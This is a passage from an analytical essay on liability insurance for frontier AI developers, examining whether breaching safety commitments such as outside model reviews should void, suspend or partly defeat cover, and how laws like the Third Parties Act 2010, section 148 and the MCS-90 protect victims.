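In a more recent case, a federal court in California ruled in October 2025 that Columbia had to defend BetterHelp, an online counselling service, against a proposed class action over the disclosure of users' health information. The two settled their dispute over cover early in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *BetterHelp, Loews Insurer Settle Coverage Case Over Privacy Suit* (2026). The case did not involve a broken safeguard, but it shows that a court can require an insurer to defend a policyholder before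 anyone decides whether the insurer must pay a settlement or judgment.

State law determines whether an insurer that later proves the breach can recover the money. To reclaim the settlement, Columbia Casualty relied on *Blue Ridge v Jacobsen* (2001), in which the California Supreme Court let an insurer recover a settlement it had paid under a reservation of rights. California also lets insurers recover the cost of defending claims that were never potentially covered. However, a New York appeal court held in *American Western Home v Gjonaj* (2020) that an insurer could not recover defence costs unless the policy provided for it.

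The dispute also creates a conflict of interest for the defence lawyers. In defending against the victims' claims, the developer wants to show that it tested Model A carefully, but the insurer would benefit from evidence that the developer did not. If such a conflict could affect how a lawyer chosen by the insurer runs the case, California law entitles the policyholder to an independent lawyer at the insurer's expense.

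English liability policies more often reimburse defence costs than require the insurer to run the defence, and some policies for large American companies work the same way. An insurer that believes cover is suspended may refuse to pay until a court or arbitrator decides, leaving the developer to fund both its defence and the dispute over cover. A developer can negotiate for the insurer to advance defence costs, with repayment if the insurer proves the breach. It should also check whether those costs count towards the limit. In the worked example, the losses equal the limit, so if all of them were covered and defence costs counted towards it, each dollar spent on lawyers would leave a dollar less for the victims.

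## Do injured people lose compensation when the developer breaches its policy?

Injured people can lose compensation because they are not parties to the liability insurance contract between the developer and its insurer. In loss 3, the victims of the misuse of Model A have an $80m claim against the developer, which has a separate claim against its insurer for the same sum. If the insurer can refuse to pay because nobody reviewed the model, the developer still owes the victims $80m and has to pay it from its own funds. If the developer is bankrupt, the victims are left with a judgment they cannot collect.

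Trout points out that if a large accident bankrupts the developer, victims or taxpayers bear the cost, which in effect subsidises the risks the developer took. A shortage of money may also cause both the bankruptcy and the broken safety promise, since a developer might stop paying for outside reviews a few months before it fails.

### What a victim can claim under the 2010 Act

When a UK company fails, its creditors normally share whatever it owns. The *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010* makes an exception for liability insurance. Once the policyholder enters an insolvency procedure listed in the Act, such as administration or liquidation, its rights against the insurer pass to the person it harmed.

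That person can sue the insurer directly. The court can decide in a single case whether the policyholder was liable, for how much, and whether the policy covers it, but the insurer owes nothing until the claimant has established that liability and its amount. Claimants can also demand to know the policy's terms, whether the insurer has denied liability, and how much of the limit other claims have used up. Whoever receives the request has 28 days to answer.

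However, the claimant gets only the rights the policyholder had. The law firm Weightmans notes that insurers can still use nearly all their policy defences. In *Scotbeef*, the Court of Appeal recorded that both sides accepted the meat producer could take over any right to payment the warehouse firm had, but the breach had left the firm with no such right. The insurer in the worked example could likewise rely on the missing review as a defence against claims by the victims of loss 3.

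The Act removes a few defences that would be especially unfair to a claimant. Under the previous law, from 1930, an insurer could refuse to pay because the policyholder had not reported the claim, even if the victim had. Now anything the victim does towards meeting a condition counts as if the policyholder had done it. A victim can therefore give notice of a claim, but cannot meet a condition that Model A be reviewed before its release, because the model has already been released.

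A policyholder's duty to give the insurer information or assistance no longer applies if the policyholder has been dissolved (no longer legally exists) and therefore cannot perform the duty. For example, a thirty-day deadline for the reviewer's report would not bind the victims if the developer had been dissolved, but it would if the developer was only in liquidation. Even after dissolution, someone must still notify the insurer of the claim.

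Some policies pay only after the policyholder has paid the victim, which an insolvent company cannot do. The Act overrides such clauses, but in marine insurance only for death and personal injury. It also cancels any term that ends or changes the cover because the policyholder becomes insolvent. None of these exceptions deals with a safety promise that the developer broke before the accident.

Other provisions favour insurers. If an insurer could have deducted an unpaid premium from a payment to the policyholder, it can also deduct that premium from what it owes the victim. The Act also excludes reinsurance, so if a developer insured itself through a captive insurer and both became insolvent, victims could not use the Act to claim from the captive's reinsurer.

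The Act may not help the victims of an American developer. It can apply wherever the policyholder is based and whichever law governs the policy, but the insolvency procedures it lists are British and Northern Irish. It would not cover a San Francisco company that went through only a US bankruptcy. American states have their own rules. California and New York, for example, require many liability policies to let a person with an unpaid judgment sue the insurer, but subject to the policy's terms, so a breach that defeats the developer's claim will usually defeat the victim's too.

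### When the insurer must pay first

Lawmakers have gone further for road accidents. Under section 148 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a motor insurer in Great Britain cannot rely on certain restrictions in the policy to avoid paying for harm that the law requires drivers to insure. The restrictions are those based on:

- the driver's age or physical or mental condition
- the condition of the vehicle
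- the number of people it carries
- the weight or physical characteristics of its goods
- when or where someone uses it
- its horsepower, cylinder capacity or value
- any particular apparatus it carries
- any means of identification it carries, other than those required by vehicle registration law

The insurer of the car that skidded on ice with a broken headlight can refuse to pay for the car itself. But if the car hit a pedestrian, the insurer would have to compensate the pedestrian, because section 148 stops insurers from using a promise about the vehicle's condition, such as roadworthiness, against the victim. The insurer could then recover the money from the driver. Section 148 also stops insurers from using conditions about what happens after an accident, such as a requirement that the driver give prompt notice, against the victim.

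Section 148's list does not include the purpose of a journey, so the section does not apply to a clause limiting cover to private use. A law that protected AI victims with a similar list would have to anticipate the safeguards that insurers might choose. If the list mentioned outside reviews but not misuse filters, an insurer could still refuse to pay victims because the developer had switched off a filter.

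Other sections of Part VI of the Act fill some of the gaps. Section 151 requires the insurer to pay a victim who has won a judgment, even if the insurer has avoided or cancelled the policy or is entitled to do so. The insurer also cannot refuse to pay because the driver had no licence. Since November 2019, an insurer can avoid paying on the ground that the policyholder misled it only if it obtained a court declaration before the accident. But section 151 does not clearly apply when the policyholder breaks a promise that is not on the section 148 list and the breach only suspends cover under the 2015 Act.

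The United States has a broader scheme for truck operators. They must carry a minimum amount of insurance, and the Tenth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, noted that most interstate operators meet this requirement by adding a standard form called the MCS-90 to a policy. Under this form, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Endorsement for Motor Carrier Policies of Insurance for Public Liability* (2024), the insurer agrees to pay a final judgment against the operator whether or not the operator is solvent. It also agrees that "no condition, provision, stipulation, or limitation" in the policy, or violation of one, will relieve it of this obligation. The operator promises to repay the insurer for any payment it would not otherwise have owed.

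This wording covers exclusions as well as promises, so rewriting one as the other does not help an insurer avoid paying the victim. But some defences survive, as Barclay Damon's *The Duty to Defend* points out. The form covers only negligence, and only bodily injury, damage to tangible property and environmental restoration. It excludes injuries to the operator's employees and damage to its cargo. An AI scheme with the same definitions would leave out many of the most likely losses, such as stolen money or leaked medical records.

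Great Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* is a closer comparison for a dropped AI safeguard. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims, even if the owner failed to install a software update needed for safety. The insurer can recover the money from the owner, as far as the policy allows, if the accident was a "direct result" of that failure and the owner knew or should have known that the update was critical. The insurer therefore has to prove that the breach caused the accident only when it seeks repayment.

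| Scheme | What the insurer cannot use against the victim | Amount protected |
|---|---|---|
| Section 148 | Restrictions based on the eight listed matters, and conditions about events after the accident | No limit for death or injury; £1.2m per accident for property damage |
| Section 151 | A right to avoid or cancel the policy, or the driver's lack of a licence | The same |
| MCS-90 | Any condition or limitation in the policy | $750,000, $1m or $5m per accident, depending on the cargo |
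| 2018 Act | Any policy term that limits or excludes the liability, including one about missed software updates | The same as section 148 |

The US amounts come from *Minimum Levels of Financial Responsibility for Motor Carriers* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations. They date from January 1985, and the lowest still applies to trucks carrying ordinary cargo. Even the highest, for the most dangerous cargoes, is a sixteenth of loss 3.

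An MCS-90 insurer can cancel by giving the operator 35 days' notice. If the operator has to register with the federal agency, the insurer must also give the agency 30 days' notice. If the AI insurer in the worked example had been under the same rules and had sent its notices on 1 April, when the developer dropped its outside reviews, its obligation to victims would have ended on 6 May, more than six weeks before loss 3. Truck operators may not operate without cover, so under a similar rule the developer would have had to find another insurer or withdraw Model A by 6 May. If it had done neither, the victims would again have had no insurer to claim from.

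### Who bears the $80m

The table shows who would bear loss 3 if the victims had won a judgment for the full amount and the missing review gave the insurer a good defence against the developer. It assumes that an insolvent developer has nothing left for these creditors.

| Developer | Protection for victims | Victims bear | Developer bears | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent | None | $0 | $80m | $0 |
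| Solvent | Full | $0 | $80m, by repaying the insurer | $0 |
| Insolvent | None | $80m | $0 | $0 |
| Insolvent | Full | $0 | $0 | $80m |
| Insolvent | Up to $5m | $75m | $0 | $5m |

If the developer is solvent, it bears the loss with or without protection, which only changes how quickly the victims are paid and who has to pursue the developer for the money. If the developer is insolvent and pays nothing, full protection moves the whole $80m loss from the victims to the insurer. Creditors often recover something, though. If they received 10 cents on the dollar, unprotected victims would get $8m and lose $72m. With full protection, the insurer would pay the victims $80m, recover $8m from the developer and lose $72m.

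### What compulsory AI insurance would have to settle

In an AI Frontiers article, law professor Gabriel Weil argues for compulsory insurance, partly because the largest AI harms would cost far more than all of a developer's assets are worth. Under his proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were sound, while insurers would write safety rules into their policies. Weil does not say whether an insurer could refuse to pay victims after a developer broke one of those rules. If it could, victims might get nothing even though the developer had bought the insurance the law required.

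Congress has not yet had to decide whether injured people should still be compensated when a developer breaches its policy. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk, but not to buy insurance. Weil suggests amending the bill to require insurance. The amendment could include a clause like the one in the MCS-90.

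The argument for such a clause is that victims cannot prevent the breach. Weil observes that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never agreed to it. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker using Model A did not choose the developer's insurer and could not check whether anyone had reviewed the model. The insurer chose its customer, wrote the promise and could have demanded evidence that the developer was keeping it. The insurer also keeps the benefit of its bargain if the developer is solvent, because the developer has to repay it.

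Insurers would charge for the extra risk. Suppose an insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of an $80m loss while the developer is in breach, and a 50% chance that the developer would then be unable to repay anything. The protection adds an expected cost of $400,000 a year (1% × 50% × $80m), before legal expenses and the cost of holding capital. Weil argues that companies raising tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums that reflect their risks, and that those that cannot should slow down. But insurers cannot reliably tell which developers will break their promises, so careful developers would pay part of the cost of careless developers' breaches.

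Finding an insurer willing to offer cover that pays out despite a breach may be harder than paying for it. Specialist AI insurers, whose limits go no higher than $50m, would have to hold more capital if a breach no longer reduced what they might owe. Trout gives the example of insurers that lost $32.5bn in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. If a law required $200m of cover that pays out despite a breach, a developer might not find an insurer willing to sell it.

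If the market failed, Trout would have the government require catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint pool. Trout expects this to compensate victims, but also to raise premiums and make relations between insurers and developers more hostile. Lawmakers could instead protect only the first part of each loss, as the truck rules do. Insurers would find that easier to supply, but it would leave victims exposed to the largest losses, and a fixed sum could go out of date, as the truck operators' minimum has.

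Insurers could also correctly object that a right to repayment is worthless against an insolvent developer. The table shows that insolvency is the only case in which protection changes who bears the loss. But if the insurer refuses to pay, the victims bear that loss, and they have usually had less chance to prepare for it than the insurer. An insurer can charge for the risk of not being repaid, or ask the developer for a bank guarantee before the policy starts. A subsidiary of a large technology company could provide a guarantee more easily than a start-up could.

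Another option is to divide the unpaid amount among all frontier developers. Weil proposes this for catastrophes too large for insurance, modeled on the US nuclear industry, where every reactor operator contributes after a serious accident at any reactor. Lawmakers could extend it to money an insurer cannot recover after a breach. If eight other developers split the $80m equally, each would pay $10m, even if it had kept all its own safety promises.

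## Should a dropped commitment void cover, suspend it, or defeat only linked losses?

The insurer and the developer can decide in the policy what happens to cover when the developer breaks a safety promise, within limits that legislators can change. In the worked example, the developer drops its outside reviews on 1 April, has tested and repaired Model A by 15 August, and suffers $200m of losses over the year. The amount the insurer pays depends on whether the breach voids cover, suspends it, or defeats only linked losses.

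| Consequence of the breach | Losses paid | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | None | $0 |
| Discharge | 1 | $20m |
| Suspension | 1, 5 | $30m |
| Suspension, with irrelevant breaches excused (UK Act) | 1, 2, 5 | $80m |
| Contribution rule (Nebraska) | 1, 2, 5 and possibly 3 and 4 | $80m to $200m |

A good rule would discourage the developer from dropping a safeguard and give it a reason to restore one it has dropped. The rule should also be easy to apply, treat the developer fairly, give the insurer few chances to avoid paying claims it ought to pay, and keep cover affordable. These aims conflict, and the best compromise depends on which safeguard the developer dropped.

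### What a developer risks by dropping a safeguard

An example with invented figures shows how the rule affects deterrence. A developer can save $7m by dropping its outside reviews for a year. The chance that someone will misuse one of its models and cause an $80m loss is 2% with the reviews and 6% without them. There is also a 10% chance of an unrelated $50m loss, such as a billing breach, with or without the reviews.

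If the developer loses all its cover for the year, its expected uninsured loss is $9.8m (6% × $80m + 10% × $50m). That is more than the $7m it would save by dropping the reviews, so it keeps them. If it loses cover only for misuse, its expected uninsured loss is $4.8m (6% × $80m), which is less than the saving, so it drops the reviews. If the insurer can prove the link only half the time, the expected loss falls to $2.4m.

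Even the loss of all cover deters a developer only if it expects its insurer to discover the breach. If the developer thinks it has more than about a 29% chance of hiding the breach, the expected cost falls below $7m. Hiding it may not be difficult, because an insurer handling a billing claim has little reason to ask who tested the models.

Insolvency weakens every result, because a company with assets of $20m can lose only $20m, whether the uninsured loss is $50m or $80m. The table leaves out the small chance that both losses happen in the same year.

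| Consequence of a year-long breach | Expected cost to a developer that can pay | Expected cost with assets of $20m |
|---|---|---|
| Loses all cover | $9.8m | $3.2m |
| Loses cover for misuse only | $4.8m | $1.2m |
| The same, with the link proved half the time | $2.4m | $0.6m |

If the developer's assets are below about $44m, even losing all cover costs it less than the $7m it saves. The largest developers have far more than that, but they could also cause far larger losses. Weil argues in AI Frontiers that increasing a court judgment beyond a company's liquidation value adds no deterrence. The threat of withdrawing the insurance that would pay such a judgment is limited in the same way.

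Deterring the developer from dropping the reviews may also be undesirable. In the model, dropping them adds $3.2m of expected loss (4% × $80m) and saves $7m. If a misuse did only $80m of harm, the reviews would cost more than the harm they prevented, and a rule that forced the developer to keep them would waste money. The reviews are worth $7m only if each misuse does at least $175m of harm. Harm on that scale is plausible for AI, because victims cannot recover for every kind of harm, but someone would have to make the case for each safeguard.

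### The case for ending cover

Avoidance is hard to defend when the developer broke its promise only after the policy began. In the worked example, it would take away the $20m for loss 1, which occurred while the developer was keeping its promises. The penalty would also depend on luck, because a developer with a $20m claim pending before the breach would lose $20m, while one with no earlier claims would lose nothing extra for the same conduct. Avoidance makes more sense if the developer misled the insurer at the start, for instance if its board had decided in December to stop the reviews in April and told nobody.

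A better argument for discharge is that a warranty describes the risk the insurer agreed to take, so an insurer that refuses to cover a different risk is only keeping to its bargain. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission credit the law professor Howard Bennett with a helpful account of this view. They reply that most other countries do not accept it, and that discharge often gives the insurer more than it lost.

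Bennett himself told the Commissions that there was no logical reason for the discharge to be permanent. The theory explains why an insurer should not cover untested models, but not why the insurer should keep refusing claims after the developer has tested and repaired them.

Discharge is also simple to apply. The insurer has to prove what the developer promised and that it broke the promise, but nobody has to work out what would have happened if the developer had kept it. The threat of losing cover can also put a developer's other business at risk. Trout notes that when terrorism cover became scarce after the attacks of 2001, major construction projects stopped because bank loans often required such cover. An AI developer whose lenders or customers insist on insurance might lose contracts along with its cover.

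But discharge encourages both sides to keep quiet. A developer that has permanently lost its cover gains nothing by admitting the breach, and an insurer that suspects one can wait to see whether the developer makes a large claim.

The Commissions gathered some evidence on how often insurers exploit technical breaches. In 2006, they studied 68 decisions by the UK's financial ombudsman, who handles complaints from consumers and very small businesses. They found no insurer that had refused a claim solely because of an unconnected breach of warranty. But the research group Mactavish told them that warranties were the third most common ground for disputes over claims. The ombudsman's cases are a poor guide to how insurers would treat frontier developers, since an insurer has much more to gain from a technical defence when the claim is for $50m.

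### The case for suspending cover

Suspension gives the developer a reason to resume its reviews. Suppose the developer in the model dropped them in January and reconsiders at mid-year, and the risk is the same in each half of the year. Reviews for the remaining six months would cost $3.5m.

Under suspension, the developer would restore the reviews, because doing so regains $4.9m of expected cover, half of the $9.8m it would otherwise bear over a year. Under discharge, restoring them regains no cover. The reviews would still reduce the developer's risk of a misuse loss, but that benefit is worth only $1.6m over six months, so the developer would not restore them. A developer with assets of $20m would not restore them under either rule, because even under suspension it would be protecting only $1.6m of its own money.

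Business policyholders wanted suspension before Parliament required it. In November 2013 Airmic, an association of corporate risk managers, advised its members to ask for it immediately and published sample wording. The Commissions welcomed this but noted that, without a change in the law, getting suspension depended on the insurer's goodwill or the policyholder's bargaining power.

Suspension is less effective at deterring a short, profitable breach. Suppose that skipping a review lets a developer launch two weeks before a rival and earn an extra $7m. If it then completes the review, it has lost only two weeks of cover, worth about $0.4m in the model. Even if the insurer also excludes later harm that began during the gap, as the UK Act does, the developer may decide that launching early is worth the risk.

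The other objection to suspension is that it also removes cover for unrelated losses. A developer that skips a model review loses its cover for the billing system as well, and the insurer keeps the premium for both. Losing unrelated cover is the hardest part of the rule to justify to the developer, but it also makes suspension a strong deterrent in the model, where $5m of the $9.8m comes from the unrelated loss.

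The UK Act excuses irrelevant breaches, which reduces the deterrent to $4.8m. An insurer that wants the full $9.8m has to persuade the developer to agree to it in clear terms.

### The case for refusing only linked losses

The developer has paid for cover against both misuse and billing failures, but dropping a model review affects only the risk of misuse. A rule that defeats only linked losses lets the developer keep its cover for billing failures.

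With perfect evidence, a rule that defeats only linked losses would match the penalty to the added risk. In the model, a third of the misuse losses that occur without reviews would have happened even with them. If a court could identify those losses, the insurer would pay for them and refuse the rest. The developer's expected uninsured loss would then be $3.2m, equal to the expected loss it had added by dropping the reviews. It would still drop them to save $7m, but on these figures the harm the policy covers would not justify stopping it.

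The rule need not make insurance much more expensive. An insurer whose customer keeps the reviews expects to pay $6.6m in claims. If the customer drops them and the insurer refuses every misuse claim, it expects to pay $5m. If the insurer can prove the link only half the time, it expects to pay $7.4m, which is $0.8m more than it priced for, before legal fees. Full suspension would be cheaper for the insurer, but partly because it could then refuse unrelated claims.

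Legal fees could be large, though, and the Commissions gave up their own causation proposal partly for that reason. They also recount that New Zealand's law reformers were concerned that courts had made insurers pay despite blatant breaches of terms that set the limits of the risk. The reformers recommended exempting terms about a driver's age or experience, the area covered and commercial use. A promise not to train models above a certain level of ability might need a similar exemption.

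Linking an AI loss to a missing review would be hard, because testing the model after an accident may not show what an earlier review would have achieved. Someone could test the old version of Model A, but they would already know where the fault was. A reviewer with a week and no hints might have missed it, or the developer might not have repaired it even if the reviewer had found it.

Courts usually decide such questions on the balance of probabilities, so a small difference in the estimate can make a large difference to the result. If experts put the chance that a review would have prevented loss 3 at 45%, the insurer cannot prove the link and pays $80m. At 55%, it pays nothing. A developer that expects its reviewer to miss most faults can therefore drop the reviews with little risk of losing a claim under this rule, even if the reviews would prevent many accidents.

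Suppose three safeguards could each have stopped an attack: an outside review, a filter on the model's answers, and monitoring of suspicious accounts. The developer skipped the review, and the other two failed. The developer can argue that it reasonably relied on those two. The insurer can answer that developers use several safeguards because any one may fail, and that the missing review contributed to the loss. The policy should specify whether contributing to the loss is enough to defeat the claim, or whether the breach must be the main cause.

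Dropping a pause commitment creates a different problem because it affects every later model. If the developer should have stopped training in April, a model it releases in September and a later model trained on that model's outputs might not have existed without the breach. A simple "but for" test would link every loss from those models to the broken promise, including a defamation claim that has nothing to do with dangerous abilities.

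The New Zealand Court of Appeal rejected that test in *New Zealand Insurance v Harris*, which Song discusses. A tractor burned while hired out in breach of its insurance policy. The court asked whether the hiring had increased the risk of the loss. If an insured dropped a pause commitment, a court could similarly ask whether the missing safeguards made the harm more likely.

The developer might reply that the victim would have been harmed even if it had paused, because the attacker would have used a rival's model instead. That may be true, but the rival would then have faced the claim, and the developer's insurer would have had nothing to pay.

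### Who should have to prove the link

When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof determines who bears the loss. Suppose that a review would have helped in half of all misuse cases, and that nobody can tell whether it would have helped in the other half. The developer's expected uninsured loss is $2.4m if the insurer has the burden, as in Nebraska, and $4.8m if the developer has it.

The best argument for placing the burden of proof on the insurer is that it chose the safeguard and wrote the clause. If the insurer cannot show that the safeguard mattered, perhaps it should not have made cover depend on it. A policyholder may also find it very hard to prove that the safeguard would have made no difference, and could run out of money trying.

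For a frontier developer, the argument for making the insured prove that its breach did not cause the loss seems stronger. The developer holds the model, the test logs and the records of who used it. If it skipped a promised review, it also failed to create the best evidence of what the review would have found. If the insurer had the burden, a developer could benefit from having tested less. But the insurer should still have to prove the breach itself, and a small company without its own experts might deserve more lenient treatment.

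Tort law has faced similar gaps in evidence. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), as Song recounts, a man who had worked with asbestos for several employers developed cancer and could not show whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that it was enough to prove that each employer had increased the risk.

Song also describes two approaches that the legal scholar R. W. Wright considered for such cases. A court could accept weaker proof than usual or compensate the victim for the lost chance of avoiding the injury. Applied to insurance, the lost-chance approach would divide the claim. If a review had a 60% chance of preventing loss 3, the insurer would refuse $48m and pay $32m. This avoids the sudden jump at 50%, but the parties would still have to pay experts to estimate the percentage unless they agreed on one in the policy.

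### Australia's section 54

Section 54 of Australia's Insurance Contracts Act 1984 (AustLII) can reduce a claim instead of defeating it. It applies when a policy would let the insurer refuse a claim because of something the policyholder did, or failed to do, after the contract began.

A court first asks whether that conduct could reasonably be regarded as "capable of causing or contributing to a loss" that the policy covers. If it could not, the insurer must pay but can deduct an amount that fairly reflects the prejudice (the disadvantage) it suffered. For example, sending the reviewer's report late after a claim cannot have caused the original harm. If the delay cost the insurer $1m in extra investigation, the insurer would pay $79m of an $80m claim.

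If the conduct could have caused such a loss, the insurer may refuse the claim unless the policyholder proves that the conduct caused no part of it. If the policyholder proves this for only part of the loss, the insurer must pay that part. Skipping an outside review could plainly cause a misuse loss. The developer in the worked example could still recover the $50m for the billing breach by proving that the missing review played no role. For loss 3, it would have to show what a review would have found. If it could prove that $30m of the $80m came from an attack that a review could not have helped prevent, it would recover that $30m.

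The section also protects a policyholder that acted to keep people safe or preserve property, or that could not reasonably have complied. A developer could probably rely on this protection if it cut off its reviewer's access because an intruder had taken over the reviewer's account.

The High Court of Australia's summary of *Maxwell v Highway Hauliers Pty Ltd* (2014) shows how the statute works. A trucking company's policy gave no cover when the driver lacked a minimum score on a particular test. Two untested drivers had accidents. The insurers conceded that the missing tests could not have contributed to the losses and had not prejudiced the insurers. The court unanimously held that they had to pay.

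The trucking company also won damages for the insurers' breach of contract. Allens' *Section 54 of the Insurance Contracts Act* (2014) warns insurers that wrongly refusing a claim can make them liable for substantial further losses. This liability discourages opportunistic refusals in a way that a rule about the original claim cannot, because an insurer that risks paying only what it already owed has little to lose by refusing.

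An AI insurer would be unlikely to make the same concession, because a test of a model may reveal a fault that the developer then repairs, whereas a driver can be skilled without taking a test. The driver's case is more like a dispute over a missing certificate for a model that someone had tested thoroughly.

Section 54 can also make the payout uncertain. Suppose a developer fails to tell its insurer about a framework change, and a court decides that the silence could not have caused a loss. The insurer might claim that, had it known, it would have charged another $3.2m, or cancelled the policy and owed nothing. The amount it has to pay would then depend on a guess about what it would have done. The insurer cannot avoid this problem with a stricter clause, because the *Insurance Contracts Act 1984* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1984) prohibits contracting out.

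### Remedies that grow with the breach

Some cyber insurers use graduated terms for software that a policyholder has not updated. Chubb (2021) gives policyholders 45 days to install a patch after a flaw appears in a US government database. Cover continues after that, but the policyholder's share of any loss from the flaw rises at days 46, 90, 180 and 365. Chubb says it allows the grace period because even a well-run company may need time to test a patch.

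A competing insurer, Coalition, calls the logic of unpatched-software exclusions flawed. It says brokers have resisted them and few insurers use them, although it had recently seen several new ones. Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025) quotes an industry source who fears the exclusions will return when cover becomes scarcer. AI developers already face a shortage of cover, so they may have to accept terms that cyber customers can refuse.

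A grace period suits patching better than model review, because a company needs time to repair a newly discovered flaw, while a developer can delay a model's release until someone has tested it. With a 45-day grace period, the developer in the example could have sold the untested Model A until mid-June without affecting its cover.

An AI insurer could instead reduce its payments in steps from the day of release. For example, the developer might bear 25% of any loss from misuse in the first 30 days, 50% from misuse after that until day 90, and all of any loss from later misuse. Losses 3 and 4 both stem from misuse in June, between 31 and 60 days after the release, so the insurer would pay $40m and $20m. Including the other three losses, it would pay $140m in total. The developer would have a growing reason to complete the review, and neither side would have to prove what the review would have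 found.

A higher deductible can also work without proof of a link. Suppose the developer in the model must pay the first $30m of any loss that happens while a review is missing. The developer's expected cost is $4.8m (16% × $30m), the same as if it lost all cover for misuse. But the insurer would still pay $50m of an $80m misuse loss, so victims would be better protected if the developer became insolvent. The disadvantage is that the deductible also applies to the billing breach.

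A short cure period may be enough for an accidental lapse. If a misuse filter fails overnight, the policy could preserve cover as long as the developer tells the insurer within two days and repairs the filter within a week. A cure period should not apply to a deliberate decision to drop a safeguard, because the developer could then go without the safeguard for the length of the period and keep its cover.

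The insurer could also reprice the policy. Weil's article in AI Frontiers proposes reassessing the risk after a major change, such as starting a new frontier training run or deciding to publish a model's weights. It compares this with workers' compensation insurance, where insurers estimate the employer's payroll at the start of the year and adjust the premium at the end.

In the model, a fair extra premium for a year without reviews would be $3.2m. The developer would still save $3.8m after paying it, so repricing would not keep the reviews in place. But it would make the developer pay for the added risk before any accident, which matters if the developer might later be insolvent. An insurer could deter the breach by charging more than the $7m saved by skipping the reviews, but a developer short of money might then hide the change.

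Cancelling the rest of the policy is a harsher alternative. Where *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 3426* (Public.Law) applies, an insurer can generally do this after the first 60 days only for listed reasons, including a violation of a policy condition that substantially and materially increases the hazard. The insurer must give 15 days' notice, and may raise the premium instead. In the worked example, notice on 1 May would leave the developer with cover for loss 1 only, as discharge would, but the developer would have 15 days to look for another insurer.

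### Matching the consequence to the commitment

No single consequence suits every promise in a safety framework. The table suggests a default for each type of commitment.

| Commitment | Suggested consequence of breach | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the insurer about changes, or sending it reports | Deduct what the delay cost the insurer | Late paperwork rarely causes harm |
| Keeping a filter or security control running | A short cure period for accidents, then a rising share of related losses | Systems fail, and logs can show for how long |
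| Having each model reviewed before release | No cover for misuse of that model until the developer has tested and repaired it | The insurer can identify the model without proving what a review would have found |
| Keeping the framework as a whole | Notice, then a new premium or cancellation | One revision may strengthen some safeguards and weaken others |
| Pausing above a level of ability | Suspend cover for harm from the models concerned and their successors | The effects are too widespread to trace loss by loss |

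Insurance is a limited deterrent against breaking a pause commitment. A developer that breaks one can lose at most the value of its cover, which cannot exceed $200m in the worked example. A frontier developer might lose more revenue than that by pausing for a few months. The insurer can refuse to cover the models, but reliably preventing their release would take a regulator or a court order.

Outside review is where a well-drafted clause can achieve most. The Commissions advise insurers to state the consequence of a breach within the term itself. A short version might read:

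> If the insured releases a model that no approved reviewer has tested, the insurer will not pay for harm from misuse of that model if the misuse takes place before a reviewer has tested it and the insured has repaired every serious fault. All other cover continues. The insured must prove when the misuse took place.

In the worked example, the insurer would pay $80m and refuse only losses 3 and 4, because both came from misuse in June. It would not have to prove that a review would have found the fault, and the developer would keep its cover for the billing system and Model B. In the model, the developer's expected uninsured loss under the clause would be $4.8m. That is less than $7m, so an insurer that wanted to deter the developer from dropping the commitment to save $7m would need to add a deductible or a charge.

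Under the clause, the insurer would have to pay if a thief misused an unrepaired copy of the model after the developer had repaired its own. An insurer worried about theft could exclude any misuse of an unrepaired copy, whenever it happened. The developer would then carry that risk for as long as the copy existed, and might reasonably ask for a lower premium.
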